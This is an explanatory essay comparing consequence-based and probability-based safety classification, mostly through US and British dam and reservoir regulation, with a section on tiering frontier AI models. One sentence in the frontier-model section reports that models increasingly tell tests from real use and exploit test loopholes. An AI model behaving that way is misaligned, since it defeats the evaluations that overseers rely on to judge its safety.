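# Classifying AI systems by the consequence of failure rather than its probability

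## Consequence, probability and the purpose of a tier

Classifying by consequence of failure means deciding how closely to oversee something, such as a dam, a nuclear site, a piece of medical software or a bank, based on how much harm its failure would cause, regardless of how likely that failure is. Dam regulators in the United States have worked roughly this way since the late 1970s. Legislators, AI companies and researchers now classify AI systems too, but on several grounds, and the harm a failure could cause is only one of them.

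### Hazard, risk and expected harm

The probability of failure is the chance that the failure happens in a given period, usually a year. The consequence is the harm that would follow if the system did fail, or if somebody misused it. Analysts count it in deaths, money, damage or disruption. Expected harm is probability multiplied by consequence, summed over all the ways in which the system could fail:

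expected harm = (p₁ × c₁) + (p₂ × c₂) + … + (pₙ × cₙ)

Here p₁ is the yearly chance of one kind of failure, such as a cracked wall, and c₁ is the harm that failure would cause. If harm is measured in deaths, the result is in deaths per year, so 0.01 means one death per century on average.

Industrial practice is rougher than the formula. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor describes it in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Assessors round each probability to the nearest power of ten, sort each consequence into a category (first aid, hospital, lasting disability, death) and place the result on a grid called a risk matrix. They multiply financial losses by their probability, but they don't usually do this for injuries and deaths. When a scenario could kill tens or thousands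 of people, they run a much longer assessment and look for several redundant layers of protection. So even in an industry that routinely estimates probabilities, how closely assessors examine a scenario depends largely on how much harm it could do.

Safety regulators draw a similar distinction between hazard and risk. OPSS, the UK government's Office for Product Safety and Standards, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm" and a risk as a function of the level of the hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm. The level of a hazard depends on how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect. The Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Hazard and Risk* gives the example of water on the floor of a room, which is a slipping hazard. If a barrier is put across the entrance, the hazard remains but the risk almost disappears, because nobody walks through. Policymakers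 nevertheless confuse the two terms, according to *The Risk versus Hazard Debate*, a paper on health and safety regulation in the UK and the EU. The confusion has practical effects because a rule based on hazard treats the room the same with or without the barrier, while a rule based on risk does not.

A tier is a class that carries fixed duties, such as inspection, audit or approval before opening. A consequence tier is assigned based on the harm a failure would cause, without estimating how likely failure is. Many safeguards, meaning measures meant to prevent or limit harm, lower the chance of an accident without changing what the accident would do, so they do not change a system's consequence tier.

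### Two facilities

Suppose a failure at Facility A would kill 200 people, and its engineers estimate the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000 a year. A failure at Facility B would kill one person, and the chance of failure is 1 in 100 a year.

| | Deaths if it fails | Yearly chance of failure | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility A | 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.002 |
| Facility B | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
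| Facility A, if the estimate is 100 times too low | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 |

B has five times the expected harm of A, but a failure at A would do 200 times as much harm as a failure at B. The ranking by expected harm can change if the engineers at A have underestimated the chance of failure. If the true chance is five times their estimate, or 1 in 20,000, the two facilities have equal expected harm. If it is a hundred times their estimate, A's expected harm is twenty times B's. The ranking by consequence stays the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the probability estimate.

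A hundredfold error in a probability estimate is plausible. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the 1986 Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. For the main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300, and NASA management, to whom the Marshall engineers reported, put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. The fleet flew 135 missions before its retirement and lost two Shuttles, or about 1 in 70.

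Investigators examined the Shuttle because it had failed, so the case does not show how often estimates miss by this much. It does illustrate why a very low estimate is hard to prove wrong. A regulator with a hundred facilities like B would see about one failure a year and could soon tell whether 1 in 100 was right. With a hundred facilities like A, the regulator would expect one failure in a thousand years. Even if the true chance at each were 1 in 1,000 a year, there would be a better than one in three chance of ten years without a failure, which would look like confirmation of the lower estimate. Feynman saw NASA officials reason this way about the rubber seals on the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded the seals on earlier flights, and the officials took the safe return of those flights as evidence that erosion was acceptable.

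However, if the estimate for A is right, a regulator who looks only at consequence will concentrate on the place where fewer people die in the long run. Estimates can also be too high. The figure of 200 deaths is an estimate too. For a factory or a dam, such a figure is often fairly good because somebody can count the people who live nearby, but where nobody can count them, a consequence ranking loses much of its advantage.

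### Deciding whom to oversee and what to repair

Whether the regulator should rank by expected harm or by consequence depends largely on what the ranking is for. Suppose a fixed sum would halve the chance of failure at either facility. On the original estimates, spending it at B prevents 0.005 deaths a year, compared with 0.001 at A. A regulator with one repair budget and some confidence in the estimates should start with B.

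Deciding whom to inspect, and how strictly, is different because inspection is one of the main ways of finding out how likely a failure is. A regulator who wanted a reliable probability before choosing whom to inspect would need the results of the inspection in advance. But the regulator can often work out the consequence from a map and a census. The consequence also indicates how much harm could follow from a mistaken probability, which at A is up to 200 deaths. That is a reason to have outsiders check the engineers' estimate at A, and to check it more often than the one at B, even though B should get the repair money.

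US dam regulators separate setting safety requirements from judging the urgency of repairs more clearly than most. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (1998) bases a dam's "hazard potential" class on the added harm that its failure or mis-operation could cause, not on its present condition. *Hazard Potential*, a notice from Hawaii's Department of Land and Natural Resources, states that the class does not indicate the likelihood of failure either. Hawaii officials use the class to set priorities for the dam safety programme and to identify extra requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (2023) reports that a move to a higher class can bring more frequent inspections, a larger spillway or a written emergency plan. Two large federal dam owners, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation,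 use separate five-step ratings for the urgency of repairs, which take the likelihood of failure into account.

The separate ratings would be difficult to do without. The *2025 Infrastructure Report Card* (2025) puts the number of US dams in the high hazard class at more than 16,700 as of August 2024. Nobody can repair that many dams at once, and the class doesn't show which of them are cracking. The class also directly affects who is prepared for a disaster, so a consequence tier protects people only if whoever assigns it judges the consequence correctly. In March 2019 a hydropower dam in Nebraska failed in an icy flood, with loss of life. The Congressional Research Service notes that the dam had no formal emergency plan because it was not in the high hazard class.

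The same two jobs exist for AI. One is to decide which developers or systems must submit to outside testing, reporting or approval. The other is to decide which known weakness a developer should fix first, such as a flaw that lets users talk a model out of its refusals or a gap in the security around the model itself. A ranking that works well for one job may be a poor guide for the other. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, a review of schemes for classifying AI systems, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) argue that people sort things in order to act on them, so a classification is good or bad only for a specific purpose. They also argue that a classification should be simple, clear and stable over time.

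### Frontier models and the ways to sort them

Most of the current argument about tiers concerns frontier models, i.e. general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, stresses that any legal definition has to be dynamic because that level changes. "General-purpose" is the harder part of the definition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use it for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, and which others frequently adapt to particular applications. A dam can release only water, and an engineer can map the area it would flood. A single general-purpose model may draft letters in one office, write software in another and answer a chemist's questions in a third. Each use can go wrong in its own way,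 and the developer does not choose most of the uses.

Bengio and colleagues group the dangers of AI under malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These include cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, loss of human control and upheaval in the labour market. Identifying these dangers in a given model is harder than listing them. Even developers often find new capabilities hard to predict, according to a passage of their report quoted in Computer Weekly. Testing before release has also become less reliable, since models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. The companies did not need to estimate the yearly chance of an attack to make that decision.

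Such an estimate would have been hard to obtain. The engineer who wrote for MIRI observes that the oil and chemical industries usually have years or decades of failure records and detailed models of how a plant works, while frontier AI companies have benchmarks, i.e. standard tests of performance. That weakens any ranking of frontier models by expected harm. A ranking by consequence is also weaker, because these models have no single use and therefore no single failure scenario to assess.

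Those who want to sort AI systems have a choice of at least six grounds:

- Use: the task for which people employ the system, such as hiring or medical diagnosis.
- Capability: what the system is able to do, in particular what dangerous things.
- Training compute: the amount of calculation that went into making the model.
- Developer size: the revenue or spending of the company behind the model.
- Expected harm: the probability of each failure multiplied by its consequence.
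- Consequence: the harm that would follow from failure or misuse, however unlikely.

Some of these are proxies, which are easy to measure and stand in for quantities that are not. Training compute is the usual example, and Sexton considers it a workable stand-in for capability. In practice, lawmakers combine grounds. The Center for Data Innovation explains that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but keeps its strictest rules for developers with revenue of $500 million or more. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further and would aim a frontier AI statute at large developers rather than at models or uses.

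A scheme can be labelled with the word "risk" even if nobody has estimated a probability, so readers have to check. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk tier as a category based on expected harm, with the response to each category fixed in advance. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation, also recommends tiers of increasing "potential risk", but bases them on what a system can do. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases* (2023) is described as "risk-based", although its purpose is to identify the uses with the largest effects on society, including beneficial effects.

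The question is whether regulators should decide how closely to oversee a frontier model, or the company that builds it, based on the harm its failure could do, without first estimating how likely that failure is. Dam regulators can do this partly because they know what lies downstream. For a system with no single use, someone would first have to work out who and what a failure could harm.

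## Dams in the United States: how a hazard class is assigned

Under FEMA 333, the federal guideline on hazard potential, a regulator assumes that a dam has failed and works out whom and what the water would reach. A task group of federal and state engineers began work on the guideline in 1994 because the existing classification schemes had diverged. The Army Corps of Engineers had set up three classes in 1979, mainly to decide which dams to inspect first in a programme that ended in 1982. Other agencies borrowed the classes, renamed them and attached their own design standards. FEMA calls the result a "hodgepodge". Some agencies labelled the classes A, B and C, others reversed the order, and definitions of "high hazard" variously allowed for no deaths, a few deaths, or as many as ten.

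The task group kept three classes and their original names. It only defined the classes, and left each regulator to decide what each one should require of a dam's owner.

### The three classes

| Class | Deaths expected if the dam fails | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | Low, and mostly limited to the owner's property |
| Significant | None | Economic or environmental damage, or disruption of lifelines such as roads and water supply |
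| High | One or more | Not needed for this class |

A dam is classed as high hazard if its failure would probably kill at least one person, whatever the other losses. The task group described this as a major change from earlier systems. If a failure would cut off a town's water supply but probably kill nobody, the dam is classed as significant hazard. The guideline does not subdivide the high class, which therefore includes both dams that threaten one household and dams that threaten a city.

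"Failure" covers any breach that releases what the dam holds, such as water or mine waste. The guideline also covers mis-operation, for example opening a gate too far. The harm can occur upstream as well as downstream.

### Rules for judging the harm

Only incremental consequences count, meaning the harm with the failure minus the harm that the same storm or earthquake would have done anyway. Trieste (1988) explains in *Downstream Hazard Classification Guidelines*, a manual for the Bureau of Reclamation, that without this subtraction an engineer could not separate flooding caused by the dam from natural flooding. Trieste gives the example of a small dam in a basin prone to very large floods. A great storm there would kill many people, but the extra water from the dam would be imperceptible, so the dam stays in the low class.

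The engineer has to consider failure both in normal conditions and during a flood, and assign the class based on the worst probable case. Water from a failure in normal conditions, called a "sunny day" failure, may stay within the river channel and harm nobody, while the same breach during a flood may reach houses. A sunny-day failure can also be the worse case, because a great storm may already have flooded the houses it would reach, so a failure during the storm would add little harm.

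The guideline does not count the occasional passer-by, such as an angler or a hiker on the bank. FEMA concedes that any uncontrolled release, however small, could reach someone. If that possibility were enough, nearly every dam would be high hazard and the class would be useless for setting priorities. Places that many people use still count, and the guideline leaves the boundary to "judgment and common sense".

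Engineers may not lower their estimate of expected deaths by assuming that people would be warned and leave. FEMA's reason is that emergency procedures should not substitute for sound design, construction and maintenance. If evacuation counted, an owner could lower a dam's class by setting up a siren and a telephone list, and might then avoid the stricter design standards that protect people if the warning fails.

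If the failure of one dam would help cause the failure of another downstream, the upstream dam must have at least as high a hazard class as the downstream one, and the engineer has to consider the combined damage. A small dam above empty land can therefore be high hazard because its failure would help bring down a high-hazard dam further down the valley.

A project may include a main dam, side dikes and gates. The engineer evaluates each element, but the whole project gets a single class. FEMA does not explain why, but a single class makes practical sense because the same reservoir lies behind every element, and separate classes would let an owner hold a side dike to a lower standard than the main dam.

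The task group wanted regulators to review the class at every scheduled inspection, or at least every five years, because the reservoir or the land below it may have changed.

### What "probable" refers to

The word "probable" runs through the guideline, but it does not refer to the chance that the dam will fail. FEMA defines probable as likely, reasonably expected or realistic, and applies the word mainly to the deaths that would follow a failure. In the terms of the expected-harm formula, the yearly chance of losing lives to a dam failure has two factors:

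chance of deaths in a year = (chance that the dam fails) × (chance that people die if it does)

A dam's hazard class depends on the consequences of its failure, not on how likely it is to fail. Two dams of the same size above the same village get the same class even if one is new and the other is cracked.

Assigning a hazard class still requires some judgments of likelihood. The engineer has to assume a realistic failure rather than a contrived one, and judge whether anyone would be in the way. Trieste gives the example of a campsite or monument that people use for about 100 person-hours a year. If the flood there would be of borderline danger, the engineer can count no lives in jeopardy, because a visitor is so unlikely to be there. Such judgments concern matters like who lives in a valley and how often they are at home, which an engineer can usually check more easily than the odds that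 an old embankment will give way.

### From reservoir to flood map

For many large dams the class is obvious, because a town lies directly below. Small dams take more work to classify, because the engineer has to assume a breach, trace the water down the valley, and assess what its depth and speed would do to whatever is in its path.

The breach comes first because its width and opening time largely determine how fast the reservoir empties. For an earth dam, Trieste sets the width at three times the height of the water above the streambed. The opening time in minutes is 0.2 times the width in feet. A concrete arch dam is assumed to burst almost instantly. These figures are partly a policy choice, because different prediction methods give very different breaches for the same dam. The Bureau chose values near the upper end of the reasonable range, partly so that two engineers would reach the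 same class.

The engineer then does flood routing, which means calculating how the wave spreads out and loses height as it travels. This involves entering several cross-sections of the valley, usually taken from contour maps, into a computer model. Trieste recommended a simplified model from the National Weather Service. When its assumptions held, its peak depths and speeds were within 20 percent of those from a much more detailed model. The engineer can stop the calculation at the first place that settles the class. If flooding in a village one mile downstream would make the dam high hazard, nothing further down can change the result. Otherwise the calculation continues until the water is back within the river's banks or reaches a large lake or the sea.

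The output is an inundation map, which marks the land that would flood. *Assessing the Consequences of Dam Failure*, a how-to guide that Risk Assessment, Mapping, and Planning Partners prepared for FEMA, explains how local officials can use such a map to list the people and property in the flooded area. They record each building's distance from the dam, its usual number of occupants and its value, using tax records and the census. In the guide's invented example, the flooded area contains two houses, a restaurant with 115 people, a factory with 175, and a cornfield. FEMA encourages communities to do this regardless of the probability of failure.

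People inside the flooded area are not always in serious danger. Trieste therefore provides charts that plot water depth against speed, with separate charts for houses on foundations, mobile homes, cars, adults and children. Each chart has a low-danger zone, a high-danger zone and a "judgment zone" between them. Speed matters because shallow water moving fast enough can push a building off its foundation. In the judgment zone, the engineer might decide that people in a three-storey brick house are safe but those in a poorly built single-storey house are not.

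Trieste counts "lives in jeopardy", meaning everyone who would be in danger if they did nothing to escape, instead of forecasting deaths. A forecast depends on the time of day, the length of the warning and whether people heed it, and he considers these too uncertain to determine a dam's hazard class. His count will usually be higher than the number of deaths.

### A small dam worked through

A hypothetical earth dam holds 20 feet (6 metres) of water above the streambed. Trieste's formulas give a breach 3 × 20 = 60 feet wide that takes 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes to open. A farmhouse with three occupants stands two miles downstream. Between the dam and the house are a neighbour's hayfield, a county road with little traffic and a bank where people sometimes fish.

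The engineer first models a dam failure in fair weather. Suppose the model gives a peak flow of 4,500 cubic feet per second at the farmhouse, where the channel can carry 5,000 before water touches the foundation, so the family is safe. An angler might drown, but the guideline excludes occasional visitors. The neighbour would lose a crop and the county a stretch of road. Since that damage goes beyond the owner's property, the dam's hazard class is at least significant.

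Then the engineer considers the "probable maximum flood", an extreme flood that engineers use as an upper limit. In that flood the house would be deep under water even if the dam held, so the engineer does not count the deaths there when assigning the hazard class.

The case that decides the class lies between these two. Trieste tells the engineer to find the "incipient danger flood", the natural flow that only just reaches the house, and to assume that the dam fails on top of it. Here that flow is 5,000 cubic feet per second. Suppose the failure adds another 6,000, so that 11,000 cubic feet per second pass through a cross-section of 1,375 square feet. The average speed is the flow divided by the area:

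speed = 11,000 ÷ 1,375 = 8 feet per second

Suppose also that the water at the house is five feet deep, and that the chart for houses puts this combination in the high-danger zone. The storm alone would only have wetted the foundation, so the dam's failure causes the danger to all three people. At least one death is probable, so the dam is classified as high hazard.

The owner cannot lower the class by promising to telephone the family or by pointing to a recent repair. The class does, however, depend on how it is defined. Trieste's scale, which predates FEMA 333, placed dams with one to six lives in jeopardy in the significant class. He called those numbers "purely arbitrary". Earlier criteria had used the phrase "few" lives, and he took two average households of three people as a reasonable meaning of "few". Given the same flood and the same family, this dam would have been in the significant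 class on his scale.

### Duties attached to a class

The duties that come with a class differ from state to state. Even the class names still vary, according to *Hazard Potential Classification*, a reference page from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials.

The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2026) reports that state and federal regulations require an emergency action plan for high and significant hazard dams. The plan lists the warning signs of a failure and what to do about them. It depends on the same kind of inundation map, since officials need to know which streets to clear. Evacuation planning is a duty that follows from the hazard class and cannot be used to lower it.

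The class also affects the design flood, the amount of water that a dam must be able to pass safely. According to ASDSO's *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks*, a dam in a higher class may have to withstand a larger flood and a stronger earthquake. In 1988, the Bureau of Reclamation gave full safety evaluations to dams in the significant and high classes, but not to low hazard dams.

Hazard classes can do the most to direct scarce staff when states schedule inspections. According to ASDSO, the average state has about 1,734 regulated dams and ten inspectors, or about 173 dams per inspector. Even with priorities, states do not always carry out the required inspections. Brian Graber of the conservation group American Rivers told ASCE that most states cannot keep up with the inspection schedules in their own laws.

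### How many dams, and why the number grows

The National Inventory of Dams lists more than 92,000 dams, and about 18 percent of them are high hazard. ASDSO reports that 2,522 of the high hazard dams, or about 15 percent, were in poor or unsatisfactory condition in 2025. The other 85 percent had neither rating, though a resident who learns that the local dam is "high hazard" could easily assume that it is in bad condition.

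Regulators can class a dam as high hazard without a condition rating. The ASDSO fact sheet *Dam Safety in the States* covers the 13,421 high hazard dams that states regulated in 2023. Of these, 4,770 were rated satisfactory, 4,663 fair, 2,027 poor and 407 unsatisfactory, and 1,554 had no rating.

ASCE's *Dams 2021* (2020) put the number of high hazard dams at about 15,600 in 2019, more than double the figure 20 years earlier. The ASDSO fact sheet shows that the number of state-regulated high hazard dams rose by 41 percent between 2005 and 2023, from 9,525. Both organisations attribute the growth mainly to people building homes below existing dams, which engineers call "hazard creep", rather than to the construction of new dams.

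Before anyone built the farmhouse in the invented example, a failure would have ruined a hayfield and a road, and the dam would have been classed as significant hazard. The house made it high hazard, although the dam and reservoir had not changed. John Roche, who runs dam safety permits in Maryland, told ASCE how this usually happens. Over 30 to 50 years, a rural area gains houses, schools and day-care centres, the regulator reclassifies the dam, and its design no longer meets the standard for its new class.

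The owner then has to pay for an upgrade that other people's decisions made necessary. ASDSO notes that dam regulators generally have no say over local zoning, and that some developers do not know there is a dam upstream. This seems unfair to owners, many of whom are private individuals or neighbourhood associations with little money, but the people in the new houses are in as much danger as if the houses had come first. Fixing the class at the date of construction would spare the owner the expense but leave those people below a dam designed when only a field was at risk.

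### Reservoirs in Britain

England uses a similar approach with different terms. The *Reservoirs Act 1975*, as amended, allows the regulator to designate a large reservoir as "high-risk" if it thinks an uncontrolled release of water could endanger human life. The name is confusing, so the Environment Agency's guide for owners, *Reservoirs*, explains that "high-risk" does not mean a high risk of failure. The Act also allows ministers to exempt reservoirs that meet conditions on how they are built or maintained, which would make the state of the dam part of the decision.

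Owners of high-risk reservoirs in England must employ a supervising engineer at all times and obtain a written statement from that engineer every year. An independent engineer must inspect the reservoir at least every ten years, and an owner who misses the deadline for a required safety measure commits an offence. Owners of other large reservoirs are exempt from these duties but must still register their reservoirs, prepare an emergency flood plan and report incidents.

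Wales applies the same Act and is more explicit about likelihood. Natural Resources Wales' *Understand your reservoir risk designation* states that the regulator assumes the dam has failed and does not consider how likely this is. A reservoir normally counts as high-risk if the calculated loss of life is 1.0 or more, or between 0.8 and 1.0 with a large population in the flood's path. It also counts if the flow at a property, calculated as depth multiplied by speed, reaches 3 cubic metres per second for each metre of width, the point at which buildings are expected to start suffering structural damage. The flow at the invented farmhouse would be about 3.7, enough to meet this test. Where evidence is missing or doubtful, the regulator provisionally designates the reservoir as high-risk, and the owner has three months to show otherwise.

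Scottish law requires the regulator to consider probability as well as consequence, but the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) classifies reservoirs by consequence alone. SEPA's *Reservoirs briefing note* (2016) explains that the industry has no agreed standard for estimating the probability of a release consistently across the country. Scotland has three classes. A high-risk reservoir needs a supervising engineer at all times and an inspection at least every ten years. A medium-risk reservoir also needs a supervising engineer, but needs an inspection only when that engineer recommends it. A low-risk reservoir has no statutory requirement for either.

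The English and Welsh system shares a weakness with the American one in that its top class is very broad. Shaw, French and Morgan, in *Developing a new hazard classification for Reservoir Safety in England and Wales*, report that 80 percent of England's 2,136 registered reservoirs are high-risk. When their project re-sorted more than 2,000 English and Welsh reservoirs by average expected deaths, only 41 percent had a figure of 1.0 or more. So about half of the high-risk reservoirs would, on average, kill fewer than one person if they failed, yet they have the same status as reservoirs that could kill hundreds.

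Shaw and colleagues also tested whether a regulator could classify reservoirs by size instead of modelling floods. Expected deaths varied enormously among dams of similar height because they depend heavily on where people live. A French formula that multiplies the square of the height by the square root of the volume did better than either measure alone, but it doesn't account for who is downstream. These results are a reason to be cautious about using size as a proxy for consequence, including when the measure is an AI system's training compute.

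The proposed replacement has four classes, which the Environment Agency's *Scope of regulation* describes using a combination of dam height and reservoir volume, expected loss of life, and property damage. The agency's *Reservoir Safety Reform Programme* page, updated on 10 November, still listed the public consultation as planned for later in 2026. The proposal grew out of an independent review that recommended managing reservoir safety by risk, including likelihood. But many dams from before 1900 have no detailed construction records, so their chance of failure is hard to assess. The engineers and owners whom Shaw and colleagues consulted therefore generally preferred to keep basing the class on consequence and to address likelihood in a separate safety case for each reservoir.

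## Dam owners and regulators: why probability was added back

The high hazard class was broad. This did little harm while regulators used the class mainly to decide which dams needed inspections and emergency plans, but it became a problem when owners had to choose which dams to rebuild first. From the late 1980s, dam owners in Australia, Canada and the United States began to estimate how likely each dam was to fail and to use those estimates alongside the hazard class.

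### A crowded top class and a limited budget

The Bureau of Reclamation, which stores water for the western United States, changed its approach after its Teton Dam in Idaho failed in 1976. Until then, it had relied on periodic examinations and had asked Congress for repair money one project at a time, according to its *Interim Dam Safety Public Protection Guidelines* (2011). In 1978 Congress gave it general authority to modify its dams for safety, and it then had to divide a limited budget among all of them. The Bureau is responsible for 360 high and significant hazard dams and dikes, according to its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), and it cannot use the hazard class to rank them by need.

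Engineers also had doubts about design standards. Traditionally, they judged a dam safe if it met fixed rules, such as being able to pass a flood of a given size. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates hydropower dams that the federal government does not own, notes in its *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines, Chapter 1* (2016) that such rules work poorly for some dangers, including spillway gates that fail to open, human error, and internal erosion, in which seeping water carries soil out of a dam. A rule aimed at the worst flood can even make smaller floods worse. The Bureau of Reclamation gives the example of an enlarged spillway that releases more water in a moderate flood than the old one would have.

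Both agencies call their approach "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". They consider estimates of probability and consequence together with the dam's design, its condition and the cost of repairs, and the estimates alone do not determine the decision.

### From a way of failing to a yearly chance

A team of engineers first lists the dam's "potential failure modes", the specific ways in which it could release its reservoir, and describes each one as a sequence of events. In the Bureau of Reclamation's model example, water seeps through fractured granite under one end of an earth dam. The water scours soil from the base of the dam and carries it into cracks in the rock, where no filter stops the soil. The hollows join up, attempts to intervene fail, the crest collapses and the reservoir escapes. Each step is specific enough for the team to estimate its probability.

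The team then arranges the steps in an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever something may or may not happen. Multiplying along the branch that ends in failure gives the yearly chance:

chance of failure in a year = (chance of the first event) × (chance of the second, given the first) × …

Take an invented earth dam above a hamlet, with internal erosion as the failure mode:

| Step | Estimated chance |
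|---|---|
| The reservoir rises high enough for fast seepage | 0.1 a year |
| The seepage begins to carry soil away | 0.05 |
| No filter or other layer stops the erosion | 0.5 |
| The hollows join into a channel through the dam | 0.4 |
| The operators fail to stop it in time | 0.5 |

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 a year

Flood and earthquake specialists estimate the chance of the triggering event separately, using published procedures. The other figures are mostly expert judgments. For each step, the team starts from 0.5 or the known frequency of similar incidents and lists the facts that make the step more or less likely at this dam. The members then adjust the figure. A facilitator challenges unreasonable estimates and can stop the session if the team keeps misreading the evidence.

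The team repeats this for every credible failure mode and usually adds up the results. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that an extreme flood overtops and destroys the hamlet dam. The total chance of failure is then 0.0006 a year, or about 1 in 1,700.

### Estimating the deaths

For most of its dams, the Bureau estimates deaths by applying a fatality rate to the people in the flooded area. The rate depends mainly on how severe the flood is and how much warning people get. The Bureau derived its rates from about 60 floods over 100 years. None of them involved the rapid flooding of a very large city, so the Bureau sometimes also uses computer simulations. FERC's *Engineering Guidelines* (2020) recommends putting more effort into the estimate when more lives are at stake. A simulation may be a waste of money for a dam that is very unlikely to kill anyone, but modelling evacuation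 routes may be worthwhile for a dam that could cause mass casualties.

This estimate is meant to predict how many people would actually die, so warning time lowers it, although warning time cannot lower a dam's hazard class.

Multiplying each failure mode's yearly chance by its expected deaths, and adding up the results, gives the "annualised life loss". This is the expected-harm formula with only deaths counted. Suppose internal erosion at the hamlet dam would kill four people, and overtopping would kill two because the storm would give more warning:

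(0.0005 × 4) + (0.0001 × 2) = 0.0022 deaths a year

### The probability-fatality chart

The team plots its results on a chart with the yearly chance of failure on the vertical axis and the number of deaths on the horizontal axis. Both scales rise in steps of ten. A guideline in three parts runs across the chart:

- Up to 10 deaths, it is level at a failure chance of 1 in 10,000 a year.
- From 10 to 1,000 deaths, it slopes down so that expected deaths stay at 0.001 a year. At 100 deaths, for instance, the guideline chance is 1 in 100,000.
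- Above 1,000 deaths, it is level again at 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

The further a dam is above the line, the stronger the case for reducing its risk or studying it more closely. The Bureau of Reclamation defends the 1 in 10,000 guideline by comparing it with the average US resident's chance of dying from any cause in a given year, which was about 0.009 in 2019, or 90 times as high. That comparison rather favors the guideline because most deaths occur in old age. A school-age child's yearly chance of dying is only slightly more than 1 in 10,000, so for a child who would not survive the flood, a dam at the guideline adds nearly as much risk of death as everything else combined.

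Along the sloping part of the line, dams that could kill many people must meet a higher standard. The last part is there because further improvements below 1 in 1,000,000 cost a lot for little gain, and because predictions of such rare events are hard to defend, as the Bureau acknowledged in 2011.

A second invented dam, made of concrete, stands above a city. Its failure would kill 400 people, and its engineers estimate the chance of that at 1 in 500,000 a year.

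| | Hamlet dam | City dam |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard class | High | High |
| Deaths if it fails | 2 to 4 | 400 |
| Yearly chance of failure | About 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.0022 | 0.0008 |
| Guideline chance for that many deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Position on the chart | Six times above the line | Just below the line |

On the chart, the hamlet dam has higher priority for repair money than the city dam, even though both have the same hazard class and a ranking by number of deaths would put the city dam far ahead.

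A dam that could kill 10,000 people, with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of failing each year, is exactly on the level part of the line at the far right. Its expected deaths are 0.01 a year, ten times the figure for a dam on the sloping part. Measured by expected deaths, the guideline is most lenient where a failure would be worst. The Bureau partly makes up for this by asking for extra scrutiny of any dam that could cause extreme loss of life, however unlikely its failure. It also asks its teams to look harder for practicable improvements as the possible death toll rises.

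The team has to write a "dam safety case", an argument that reconciles the estimates with the dam's design, condition and performance. Because the line is not a pass mark, the team can recommend taking no action for now on a dam above it, or doing work on a dam below it. If the team has little confidence in its estimate, it usually starts by drilling, testing or recalculating rather than rebuilding.

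### Urgency classes beside the hazard class

The Army Corps of Engineers gives each of its dams one of five Dam Safety Action Classes, which run from very high urgency to normal. FERC uses a similar five-step scale, which FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines, Chapter 4* (2016) sets out in detail:

| Class | Urgency | Typical dam |
|---|---|---|
| I | Very high | Failure is under way, or the combination of likelihood and consequence is extreme |
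| II | High | Failure could begin in normal operation or after an event such as a flood, and is too likely to allow delay |
| III | Moderate | Risk is moderate to high |
| IV | Low | Risk is low, but the dam may not meet every engineering guideline |
| V | None beyond routine care | Risk is very low and the dam meets every guideline |

A dam in Class I needs immediate action, which can include lowering the reservoir, while a dam in Class V needs only routine inspection and maintenance. Engineers must fully evaluate a dam before it can enter Class V, so a dam cannot get the least urgent treatment just because nobody has looked for problems.

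A dam's urgency class and hazard class change for different reasons. New houses downstream can raise the hazard class of a sound dam. A repair can lower a dam's urgency class without changing its hazard class. The hazard class also helps determine which dams are treated this way, because the Bureau's guidelines cover its high and significant hazard dams but not its low hazard ones.

FERC ranks dams within each urgency class but allows an owner to repair a lower-risk dam first if that would reduce the total risk of all its dams faster. For example, a cheap repair that can start this year may prevent more expected deaths than an expensive one that needs ten years of design.

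The agencies differ somewhat on how to treat doubtful estimates. FERC puts a dam with very high estimated risk in Class II even if confidence in the estimate is very low. The Bureau of Reclamation lists high confidence among the typical features of its two most urgent ratings, and a dam whose estimated risk is relatively high but doubtful may get only its fourth rating, "moderate priority". FERC's approach is safer if the estimate is right, while the Bureau's avoids emergency spending on a problem that may not exist.

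### Oroville, 2017: a weakness that reviewers dismissed

Oroville Dam in California is the tallest dam in the United States, at 770 feet (235 metres), and was in the high hazard class. On 7 February 2017, part of the concrete chute of its main spillway broke up while water was running down it. The operators cut the flow to limit the damage, and the lake rose. It first overflowed the emergency spillway on 11 February, according to FERC's *Incident Description*. The emergency spillway was a concrete crest above a bare hillside, which eroded so fast that the crest was in danger the next day. The authorities evacuated more than 180,000 people. The dam held, but reconstruction cost more than $1 billion.

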